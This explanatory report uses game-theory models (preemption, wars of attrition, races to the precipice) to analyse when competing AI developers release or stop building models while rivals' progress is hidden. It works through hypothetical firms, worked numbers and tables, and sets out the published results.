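# When competing AI developers stop or release a model while rivals' progress is hidden

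## The two timing decisions and what a developer can observe

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models must decide when to release a new model to outside users and when, if ever, to stop building a more capable one. Its rivals face the same two decisions, and each company sees only part of what the others have built. Economists study such problems as timing games, in which each player chooses when to act and the payoffs depend on the order in which they act. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, trace one branch of the theory to a conference on duels that the RAND Corporation held in 1949, and another to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who in 1974 modelled two animals fighting over fallen prey.

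### Release and stopping

Releasing a model means making it available to outside users. Stopping means ceasing to develop more capable models, permanently or temporarily, while keeping existing ones. Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, illustrate how different these decisions are.

Alder has finished a model but has not yet released it. If it releases before Birch does, it wins customers who will be slow to switch, and Birch gets the rest. But release also shows Birch what Alder can do, since Birch can buy access and run its own tests, and Alder cannot take that information back. Delay would also give Alder time to test and improve the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) observes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds beyond which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased. These frameworks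 determine whether a developer can deploy a model, but offer little guidance on when to do so.

Now suppose Alder stops instead. It still earns income from the model it already sells, but it gives up whatever a better model would have earned. If Birch carries on, Birch's newer models will also take some of Alder's sales. Birch sees nothing on the day Alder stops, because there is no new product to buy and an abandoned project looks much like a secret one from outside. Birch may find out months later or never. The detection lag is the time between a developer stopping or advancing and its rival learning of it.

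The lag matters because a developer may want to stop only if its rival stops too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with remarks two chief executives made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

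Models also differ on whether a stop is permanent. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm choose any pace from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any time.

### Players, best replies and hazard rates

In all these models, the players are the developers. Private information is something that one player knows and its rivals do not, such as its own progress. A noisy signal is an observation, such as a benchmark score or a rumour, that is related to the truth but can mislead. A player's best reply is the strategy that gives it the best result, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for all the players, and several of those below are.

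The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a finished model has a 20% hazard of release each month. The chance that its release falls in the first month is 20%, but the chance for the second month is 16%, because in 20% of cases the model has already been released.

### Two timing games

In a preemption game, each player wants to move just before the other. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, require that the player who ends the game receive strictly more than if its rival had ended it, whatever private information the two players hold. Their main example is the patent race, where a firm can file now or keep improving its invention in secret.

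An example with invented numbers shows how this affects Alder and Birch, which each have a model ready. A first release today is worth $100 million, each further month of work adds $10 million, and whoever releases second gets $40 million. If both release in the same month, each has an even chance of counting as first. If both wait six months, each can expect $100 million, the average of $160 million and $40 million. But if Alder expects Birch to release in month six, Alder's best reply is to release in month five, which earns it $150 million for certain. Birch can work this out, and its best reply is to release in month four. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, until both release today and each can expect only $70 million. Immediate release is the equilibrium, and together the companies can expect $60 million less than if both had waited six months. Economists call this process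 unravelling. It depends on each company knowing that the other has something to release. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where neither knows that, unravelling happens only gradually.

A war of attrition reverses the incentive, because each player wants the other to give up first, though both lose by waiting. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, call the player that moves first the leader and the other the follower. Three conditions define the game: the follower's payoff is higher than the leader's at the same date, it is higher than the payoff from a tie, and the leader's payoff falls as time passes. A player therefore prefers to wait if its rival is about to move, but prefers to move soon if it must go first.

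Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, works through the simplest version. Suppose the market is worth $1 billion to the last company left in it, and staying in the race costs each company $100 million a month. Alder's expected gain from staying another month is $1 billion times the chance that Birch quits during that month. Alder is indifferent between staying and quitting when that chance is 10%, the monthly cost divided by the prize. If both companies quit at random at that rate, neither can do better by changing its plan, so this is an equilibrium.

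This equilibrium is also expensive. If each of the two companies quits at a rate of 10% a month, the contest ends at a rate of 20% a month and lasts five months on average. Together they spend $200 million a month, so their expected spending is $1 billion, the whole value of the prize. Rent dissipation, the share of a prize's value that contestants use up in competing for it, is therefore complete. The same game has another equilibrium, in which one company quits at once, the other never would, and neither wastes money on fighting. But the theory gives no basis for predicting whether Alder or Birch would be the one to quit.

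In the random equilibrium, each player quits at a rate that keeps its rival indifferent between quitting and continuing, so the rate depends on the rival's valuation and not on the player's own. If winning is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other, the player that values it less wins two times in three. Levin calls this strange, and gets more sensible behaviour by adding a small chance that a player will never quit.

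As a first approximation, release can be treated as preemption and stopping as attrition, though either decision can contain both forces. Park and Smith sort timing games by whether having more predecessors helps (attrition) or hurts (preemption). They also study games in which a middle position is best, such as a radio phone-in that rewards the seventy-seventh caller. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, describe firms that earn money while they wait, such as an incumbent that keeps selling an old product before introducing the one that will displace it. Similarly, an AI developer whose current model still sells well may be in no hurry to release a successor, even if there are rewards for being first.

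The literature also distinguishes "noisy" from "silent" timing games, a distinction unrelated to noisy signals. In Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson's usage, a game is noisy if a player learns of its rival's move in time to react. In a silent game, each player commits to a date at the outset. A release is close to the noisy case once it has happened, though a developer may have had to fix its release date months earlier. Stopping remains close to the silent case even after it has happened.

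### What may be hidden

The most obvious secret is the rival's capability. Alder can learn something from Birch's released model, but Birch may have a better one running internally. The difference between the two is the internal-public gap. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, each firm's innovation improves at random moments by random amounts, and only that firm sees the improvements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes a simpler assumption, a fixed lag between development and deployment. If the lag is six months, Alder knows in October exactly what Birch had in April but nothing of what Birch has done since. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* hides even the rival's existence, since each competitor comes into play at a random time and becomes visible only when it moves.

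Costs may be hidden as well. Alder can use Birch's products without learning what Birch pays for computing power or how long its investors will tolerate losses. Hidden costs matter most in a contest to outlast the other side. In Levin's version, only the ratio of the prize to the cost affects behaviour, so not knowing a rival's costs poses the same problem as not knowing how much it values the market. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an early example, a 1986 model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which two firms fight over a market and each knows only its own marginal cost.

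The companies also don't know whether another year of work will produce the next generation of models or whether the method has run out. Each has relevant results that the other has not seen. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models firms that gather such evidence privately, at a cost, before they take an irreversible step. In this model, a firm may observe either a breakthrough, which proves the technology feasible, or a breakdown, which proves it infeasible. Confidence that the technology is feasible can feed a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes rival states willing to accept a mutual pause under a wider range of conditions.

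Finally, a developer may not know whether its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* isolates this uncertainty by having both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, so a firm that knew when its rival stopped would know everything about the rival's technology. When Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption of perfect observation, news of a stop arrives after a random lag with a constant hazard. If that hazard is 25% a month, the news takes four months on average.

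### What may be wasted

In this report, competition is wasteful when developers give up money, testing time or safety and end up jointly worse off. The most familiar kind is duplicated spending, as when two companies pay for similar training runs or keep paying to stay in a market that will support only one of them. Some duplication is worthwhile, because a second team may succeed if the first fails. Spending is wasteful when its only purpose is to beat or outlast the other company.

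*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* describes the choice between releasing early and testing further as a trade-off between being first and being right. If a developer releases a model before adequate testing, much of the loss may fall on people outside both companies. Landolt and colleagues consider models that help both attackers and defenders of software, where delaying public release can give defenders time to make repairs. In one of their examples, Mozilla used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model. Each month of delay costs the developer the revenue it would have earned by releasing sooner.

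The gravest risk is a shared disaster, which permanently ends every firm's profits in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. Its hazard depends on the frontier, the capability of the most advanced AI model that any developer has. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a 21% chance of disaster over two years. Since only the frontier counts, a firm that stops while an equally advanced rival continues does not by itself reduce the danger. The two models differ in what a joint stop achieves. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends when the last firm stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it comes from having capabilities that exceed society's safety measures, so it persists through a pause until those measures catch up.

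One of these losses can fall while another rises. If a model's release is delayed by a month, both companies get another month of testing, but both must also pay for another month of work. This explains much of the apparent conflict among results on secrecy. A result showing that hiding capability leaves more time for testing can be consistent with one showing that hiding a stop raises the chance of disaster.

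### What a rival's silence reveals

Alder learns about Birch's progress even when Birch releases nothing. Suppose Alder initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch has a finished model, and that if Birch has one, there is a 20% chance it will release it in any given month. Suppose also that an unfinished model stays unfinished. Three months pass without a release.

If Birch has a finished model, the chance of three silent months is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. If Birch has none, silence is certain. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it predicted what happened:

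0.5 × 0.512 / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.256 / 0.756 ≈ 0.34

Alder's belief has fallen from 50% to about 34%. If Alder fears preemption, it should care about the chance that Birch releases in the coming month, which has fallen from 10% to just under 7%.

The answer changes if Birch may finish its model in the meantime. Suppose an unfinished model has a fixed chance of being finished at the end of each month. Birch's silence still makes it less likely that its model is finished, but each month that passes now also gives Birch another chance to finish it.

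| Chance per month that Birch finishes | Belief at the start | After one silent month | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 34% |
| 5% | 50% | 47% | 45% | 42% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 56% | 60% | 64% |

At 10% the two effects cancel, so a year without a release from Birch doesn't change Alder's belief. In general, the belief moves towards the monthly chance of finishing divided by the monthly chance of release, or towards certainty if finishing is at least as likely as release. The same three months without a release can therefore reassure or alarm Alder, depending on how fast it thinks Birch works.

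The 20% is an assumption about Birch's strategy, and in an equilibrium that strategy would have to be Birch's best reply. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms become willing to release weaker innovations as time passes, because each grows more afraid that the other is about to move. A rival's silence may also be evidence about the technology. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), a firm that has gone long enough without good news from its own laboratory or its rival's concludes that the project is probably unfeasible, and quits.

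Birch's silence is much less informative for the stopping decision. Birch releases nothing if it has stopped without finishing a model, and also if it is still working on one. If that model could not have been ready within the three months, Birch would have been silent in both cases, so its silence does not change their relative odds. Alder needs some other sign to tell them apart, such as a change in Birch's spending on computing.

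## One-shot race models: does knowing a rival's capability make developers less safe?

In the simplest models of an AI race, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. One developer wins, and its technology either works or causes a disaster. These models isolate the question of whether developers take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, but they can't give a release date because they don't include time.

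### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds its AI first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its project has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise succeeds.

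A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Teams also have less reason to skimp on safety when the maximum capability μ is large, because doing so rarely changes who wins. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions raises its score by the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

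Armstrong and colleagues solved three versions of this race. With no information, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. They argued that the assumption that teams don't know their own capability was close to the truth in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The assumption fits less well for a developer that can test a finished model before releasing it.

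### The calculation for two teams

Suppose that Alder and Birch are the only teams and that μ is 1.

With no information, both companies choose the same safety s, and each wins half the time. If Alder cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Each extra win is worth e × s, because Alder gets s instead of the (1 − e) × s it would have got from Birch's win. But Alder also loses ε/2, because the half of the races it would have won anyway are now less safe. The gain and the loss balance when s = 1/(2e). At enmity 1, both companies choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At enmity 0.5, both choose complete safety.

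With private information, Alder knows its own capability x but must guess how Birch behaves. Suppose enmity is 1 and Birch always gives half its capability to safety, leaving the other half as its score. If Alder aims for a score of k, it wins when Birch's capability is below 2k, which happens with probability 2k. Alder's safety is then x − k, so its expected payoff is 2k(x − k), which is highest when k is x/2. Alder's best reply is therefore also to give half its capability to safety, so it is an equilibrium for both companies to do this. The more capable company wins. The higher of two random capabilities averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%. For other levels of enmity e, the equilibrium safety is x/(1 + e).

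With public information, only the gap between the two companies matters. Suppose Alder leads by Δ and chooses safety s. Birch could overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If Birch lets Alder win, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. Birch gains by overtaking only if e × s is greater than Δ, so Alder can set its safety up to Δ/e (or 1, if lower) without losing its lead. At enmity 1, a gap of 0.1 limits Alder's safety to 0.1. At enmity 0.5, the same gap allows 0.2, and any gap of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

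The general formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

*Racing to the Precipice* states in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The table only partly supports this. Ignorance of all capabilities is safest in every row, but public information is riskier than private information in two rows, equally risky in one and safer in the other. Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and μ are low.

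### Knowing oneself and knowing the rival

In every row, most of the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 56% when each team learns its own capability, then falls to 42% when each also learns its rival's.

The reason is that a team pays for its own recklessness only if it wins. A team that doesn't know its capability expects to win half the time, so it takes that cost seriously. A team that knows it is weak expects to win almost never, and can cut its safety to almost nothing at very little cost. A slightly stronger team must then cut its own safety to stay ahead of the weak one, and so on up the scale. This chain reaction survives even when the teams barely care who wins. As enmity falls towards zero with μ at 1, the private-information formula gives a chance of disaster that falls only to one in three,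 while under public information it falls to zero. (At an enmity of exactly zero no team has any reason to cut safety, and the danger vanishes in every version.)

When teams know each other's capability, how careful they are depends on the gap between them. If one team is far behind, both know it has no hope of overtaking, so the leader can be careful without risking its lead. But if the teams are close, both know that a small cut in safety would decide the race, so each has a reason to make one.

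At enmity 1 and μ = 1 these influences cancel exactly, which explains the tie in the top row. A team gains only from winning, as in an auction where capability is the value of the prize, the score is the bid and safety is the part of the value the bidder keeps. The winner scores half its own capability in the private case and just enough to match its rival's whole capability in the public case, and both scores average 1/3.

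When μ is 2, public information makes the race more dangerous than private information, because safety cannot exceed 1. A leader with a gap of 1.5 is no safer than one with a gap of 1, so large gaps no longer make up for close races. Armstrong and colleagues showed that the difference grows with μ. Under private information, the winner can be dangerous only if every team is weak, and with n teams the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, two strong teams that are close in capability can still produce a dangerous winner, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

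Adding teams usually increases the danger. It always does with no information or public information, but under private information the effect depends on μ. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 19% with two teams and 44% with five. At μ = 4 it is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%), because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. A newer model also suggests that more competitors increase the danger, but for a different reason. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

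### Adding luck to the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption. Their players are two states competing for a military technology, but capability, safety and enmity work as before. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

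exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The parameter m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a lead affects who wins. When m is 0, each developer has a 50% chance of winning regardless of any lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret decisiveness as clarity about how research leads to results. It is likely to be high when the new technology extends a known line of research, and low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to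 forecast how long a bomb would take, and it was spending heavily to build one.

The three versions of the game require different methods. With no information, both states must choose the same safety, and a single condition, balancing the value of extra wins against the danger of less careful ones, determines it. With private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues look for a rule that assigns a safety level to every capability, and obtain it from a differential equation. With public information there are two conditions, one for the leader and one for the laggard, and except in the limit of perfect decisiveness they have to be solved by computer. The leader's condition is

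s₁ − (1 − e)·s₂ = 1 / (m × the chance that the leader loses),

as long as this does not push its safety above 1. The laggard's condition is the same with the roles exchanged. A leader that is unlikely to lose chooses a high level of safety, and so does either state when m is low, because cutting safety then buys little extra chance of winning.

### The two effects of disclosure

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart in capability, but to cut safety to get ahead when the race is close.

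In their equations, with a decisiveness of 4 and an enmity of 0.9, two equally capable states each choose a safety of 0.56, so the chance of disaster is 44%. If one state leads by 0.64, the leader chooses 0.87 and the laggard 0.45. The leader wins about 70% of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 25%. Greater decisiveness raises the risk most in close races. If decisiveness is perfect, disaster is certain for two equal states, but with the same 0.64 lead the chance of disaster is 29%, not much higher than before.

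They illustrate the effects with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal of long-range missiles, and the United States, which believed it was far behind but couldn't check, rushed to build more. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. Most states without nuclear weapons can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't race at all. South Africa built its bombs in secret from the 1970s, and no rival responded with a programme of its own.

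These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are a weak test because there is only one for each combination of gap and secrecy. Two of them also fit poorly. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead, so fear of being behind cannot explain most of the build-up. South Africa is classed as a state close to a capable leader, but it was far behind the superpowers in nuclear technology.

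Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. The loser is also usually less capable and less careful, so giving its choices more weight directly raises the danger. In their simulations, the chance of disaster rises under all three information conditions as the loser's share of responsibility grows from zero to half. This would matter for AI if a second-place developer's model could also do serious harm.

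### Does luck reverse the ranking?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* is best known for finding that public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure is safer below a decisiveness of 6 and riskier above it. They explain that when luck plays a larger part, states become more careful quickly if they can see each other's capabilities, but change their behaviour slowly if they cannot. They therefore recommend openness about capabilities early in a technology's development and secrecy near the end.

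But the formula behind the private-information results does not appear to solve the model as they describe it. It gives the safety of a state with capability x as

∫ F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ,

where the integral runs over every value c up to x, and F(c) is the probability that the rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. Without luck this reduces to x/(1 + e), the solution that Armstrong and colleagues found. With luck, the formula treats the adjusted figure as if it were a capability that a state knows when it chooses its safety, although nobody knows in advance how lucky they will be.

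The problem shows up when every state has the same capability. There is then nothing to hide, so the private-information and no-information formulas should give the same safety level. At enmity 1, the no-information formula gives 2/m, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m, which overstates the danger.

The error seems large enough to matter. Solving the private-information game numerically from the stated payoffs, with six evenly spaced levels of capability and a decisiveness of 4, gives about a 23% chance of disaster, compared with 31% for public information. In this calculation secrecy is safer, whereas the published result for the same values is that disclosure is safer. This is a rough check at a single set of values, not a published correction, and the ranking may differ elsewhere. With perfect decisiveness and the same enmity and range of capabilities, the formulas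 of Armstrong and colleagues give 49.5% for both private and public information.

Luck makes the race safer under all three information conditions, because cutting safety helps a developer less when the better performer may lose anyway. This reasoning does not depend on the disputed formula, but the claim that luck makes disclosure safer than secrecy remains unproven.

The two papers' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Even without luck, whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary, as the table above shows. Two AI companies may well have an enmity below 1, since each would presumably prefer a rival's success to a catastrophe that harmed them both. An enmity below 1 favours disclosure if cutting safety can make up for most differences in capability, but not if capability dominates. In both papers, a developer is safest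 when it does not know its own capability, but nobody can arrange that in practice.

### When rivals can see effort

Capability is fixed in both models, but a developer can also learn about a rival's choices, such as a large order of computing equipment. This changes the incentives, because the rival can consider how observers will react when it makes that choice.

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) studies players who arrive one after another and each choose their effort once. In the main example, they compete for a prize worth 1, each player's chance of winning is their share of the total effort, and each unit of effort reduces the player's payoff by 1. The contest's organiser or the circumstances determine whether later players can see earlier players' efforts.

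He proved that more information about earlier efforts always increases total effort. Near the equilibrium, a player that sees more effort from others exerts less itself. An early player whose effort is visible therefore works harder to discourage later players. They cut back, but by less than the early player added, so total effort rises.

With two identical players, visibility makes no difference in this example, and total effort is 0.5 either way. With three players, each player's effort is 0.22 if effort is hidden, for a total of 0.67. If each player sees the efforts before its own, Hinnosaar's method gives efforts of 0.36, 0.26 and 0.17, for a total of 0.79. Rent dissipation rises from 67% of the prize to 79%. Early players do better than late ones, but even the first player's expected profit is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for each player when effort is hidden. The effect grows with the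 number of players. Five players who can see earlier efforts exert more total effort than 24 players who cannot, and 14 who can exert more than 16,000 players who cannot.

If three AI companies competed for a fixed market in this way, visible spending would be more wasteful than hidden spending. Whether that counts against visibility depends on what the spending achieves. Hinnosaar notes that society may welcome effort in research, where it brings a discovery closer, but not in lobbying, where firms only compete over who gets an existing benefit.

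His result doesn't apply directly to safety. Effort in his contest counts against a player whether it wins or loses, while a cut in safety counts against a team only if it wins. He also assumes that there is no private information, so rivals can't learn how good a company's technology is from its spending. In reality, if Alder hears that Birch has doubled its computing budget, it might be discouraged, or it might conclude that Birch has found something worth scaling up.

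### What a single choice leaves out

In these models, some developer always builds the technology, and none can abandon the race or delay until its safety work is finished. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that their model assumes that developers enter the race, though staying out may be the best choice once research has a cost. The table therefore shows the chance of disaster per race. A two-year race and a twenty-year race count as equally dangerous if the winners are equally careful, even though the longer race would give people outside the companies far more time to prepare.

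A single choice also leaves developers no chance to react to each other. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams lowering their safety a little at a time in response to one another, but their mathematics covers only the end point of this process. If Alder could choose again halfway through, it could restore some of its precautions after seeing that Birch had fallen behind, or drop them if Birch was catching up. Its decision would then depend on how old its information was. Fudenberg and Koh observe in *Racing to Ruin* that questions of observability and coordination over time do not arise in a static race.

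For the same reason, these models leave out promises to be careful only if the rival is careful. Both companies make their only move before either can check what the other has done. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that information may play a different role in a longer game, where states could make agreements and respond to what they see the other side do. The companies also cannot choose when to show their capability, because the information condition is fixed before the race begins. Alder cannot publish an impressive result to discourage Birch, or keep a model secret for three months and then release it.

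## Release-timing models: moving first when rivals' progress is secret

In release-timing models, each developer chooses when to release, and its best date depends on how soon it expects its rival to move. If rivals can see each other's progress, the fear of coming second can eliminate all the gains from waiting. Secrecy about progress usually slows the race, though secrecy about the decision to release may speed it up.

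### A race between rivals that see everything

The standard benchmark is a 1985 model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which two firms decide when to adopt a new technology. Its main result, as Smirnov and Wait summarise it in *Blocking entry in a timing game*, is that when firms can observe each other's actions, the incentive to preempt can eliminate all the potential benefit of going first.

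At each date, the leader's payoff is what a firm gets by moving first, and the follower's payoff is what it gets if its rival moves first and it then responds as well as it can. As long as leading is worth more than following, each firm tries to move before the other, which pushes the first move earlier until the two payoffs are equal. Economists call this rent equalisation.

Suppose Alder and Birch each have a model that improves at a steady rate. The first release at date t earns t − 1, the second earns nothing, and both companies discount future income at a rate of 0.1 per period. Valued at date 0, the first release is worth

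e^(−0.1t) × (t − 1).

If Alder had no rival, it would wait as long as the improvement was worth more than the interest lost by waiting. One more period of work adds 1 to the value of the release and costs 0.1 × (t − 1) in interest. The two amounts are equal at date 11, so Alder would release then and earn 10, worth 3.33 at date 0.

If Birch is competing and each company can see the other's progress, each gains by releasing just before the other for as long as a first release earns anything. The race therefore ends at date 1, when leading and following are both worth nothing. The whole 3.33 is lost, although neither company has spent money fighting the other.

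Releasing second can still be worth something. Suppose the second company can keep improving its model and release it at date 11 for half of what a first release would have earned then. Releasing second is then worth 1.66, valued at date 0. Releasing first at date 3.3 is worth the same, so the companies stop undercutting each other there. One releases at date 3.3 and the other at date 11.

Rent equalisation depends on firms being able to react to each other. Smirnov and Wait note that if rivals cannot observe each other's actions, the leader can earn more than the follower. An early release is beneficial partly because the rival sees it and postpones its own. If the rival has already fixed its date, moving just ahead of it may give only a brief head start. Undercutting is also less of a threat when the gain from being first is small, because both firms may then be content to release late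 and together.

### An unseen rival

Suppose instead that Alder cannot see how far Birch has got. It believes that Birch has a constant release hazard of 0.15 per period, so the chance that Alder can still be first at date t is e^(−0.15t). Alder's expected payoff from releasing at t is then

e^(−0.25t) × (t − 1).

The risk of losing the race has the same effect as a higher interest rate. The loss from waiting is now 0.25 × (t − 1) per period, and Alder's best release date is 5. Its expected payoff is 1.15, compared with zero in the visible race.

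Date 5 is Alder's best reply if Birch is assumed to release at random, but this is not an equilibrium. If Birch knew that Alder would release at date 5, it would release just before then.

Even if the companies hide their plans, competition still moves release up to date 1 as long as each knows that the other has a model ready. The race can slow only if a company is unsure whether its rival has anything to release.

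### A rival that may not exist

Ekström and Wang (2024), in *Dynkin ghost games with asymmetry and consolation*, study two players who fully observe the same randomly changing value. Each can claim it by stopping, but neither knows whether the other exists. Dynkin games are a general class of stopping games, and the "ghost" is the possible rival.

Their solution also covers the simpler case in which the value rises at a steady rate, so it applies to Alder and Birch. Suppose the second release earns nothing, and each developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has a competing model.

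In equilibrium, any rival will have released by date 11. A company that waits until then wins only if it has no rival, so waiting is worth 50% of 3.33, or 1.66. Neither company releases before date 3.3, because until then even a guaranteed first place is worth less than 1.66. From date 3.3 to date 11, each company releases at random, at a rate that makes every date in that range equally good for the other.

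For a company that doesn't know whether it has a rival, the perceived hazard of a rival release at date t must be 1/(t − 1) − 0.1. It starts at 0.33, falls to 0.15 at date 5 and reaches zero at date 11. A hazard of 0.15 made date 5 the best reply above, but a company can be willing to choose other dates as well only if the hazard falls over time. If a company sees no release, the probability it assigns to having a rival falls from 50% at date 3.3 to 27% at date 5.

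| Initial chance that the rival exists | Earliest possible release | Expected payoff to each company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Uncertainty about whether a rival exists therefore preserves some of the value that companies lose when racing a visible rival, but slight uncertainty preserves only a little. A larger payoff for the second company to release also delays the first release. If the second company can still earn half by releasing at date 11, then with a 50% chance of a rival, the earliest release moves from date 3.3 to date 5.2. Ekström and Wang also let the two players face competition with different probabilities. If their payoffs are otherwise identical, both start releasing at the date that suits the player less likely to have a rival.

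*Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, where competitors appear at secret random times, reaches a similar conclusion: private information tends to reduce rent dissipation. It also finds that the intensity of competition doesn't simply rise or fall over time. Likewise, the hazard here is zero until date 3.3, then jumps and declines.

Leading AI developers know that their main rivals exist, so in their case the "ghost" is a finished model that a rival may or may not have ready to release.

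### Progress that only its owner can see

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms improve their innovations in secret, but each knows that the other is at work, how often improvements arrive on average and how large they tend to be. Hopenhayn and Squintani defend this assumption on the grounds that firms' research budgets and staff are usually public while their results are secret.

In the equilibrium they study, a firm releases its innovation once its value exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. If the second firm gets nothing, their condition for the threshold value z simplifies to

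(r + λ) × z = (average improvement per period) − (cost of research per period),

where r is the discount rate and λ is the hazard that the rival releases at that moment. The left side is the cost of delay, made up of lost interest and the risk of losing the prize. The right side is what the firm expects to gain by working a little longer.

To match the earlier example, let improvements arrive once per period on average and add 1 each on average, with a discount rate of 0.1 and no running cost. The threshold is then 1/(0.1 + λ). A company with nothing to fear from its rival holds out for an innovation worth 10. If the rival's hazard is 0.15, it settles for 4. If any further improvement would make the rival release, the hazard is 1 and the threshold is 0.91. (Hopenhayn and Squintani's theorems assume an upper limit on an innovation's value, which this illustration leaves out.)

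The hazard depends on what each company believes about the other. These beliefs seem to require a complicated calculation, since Alder would have to consider everything Birch might have achieved at every past date and why it did not release then. Hopenhayn and Squintani found a shortcut. Innovations never lose value and the threshold only falls, so an innovation below today's threshold was also below every earlier one. Alder therefore needs to know only that Birch's innovation is below the threshold today. If F(t, y) is the chance that an innovation is worth less than y at date t, ignoring Birch's silence, then the chance given its silence is

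F(t, y) / F(t, z(t)).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Birch's innovation would be worth less than 2 by now, and a 60% chance that it would be worth less than 4. If the threshold is 4 and Birch has released nothing, the chance that its innovation is worth less than 2 is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

Because Birch has not released, Alder can rule out the best innovations Birch might have had. But the longer Birch has been working, the closer its innovation is likely to be to the threshold, so the hazard rises. In the example, the threshold starts at almost 10, because Birch is very unlikely to make so much progress at once. The race unravels only gradually because the threshold falls towards 0.91 as Alder comes to expect that Birch's next improvement will be enough to make Birch release.

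### Secrecy compared with openness and collusion

Hopenhayn and Squintani compare this race with one in which both firms see all progress. They find that the public race is shorter on average if payoffs meet some further conditions.

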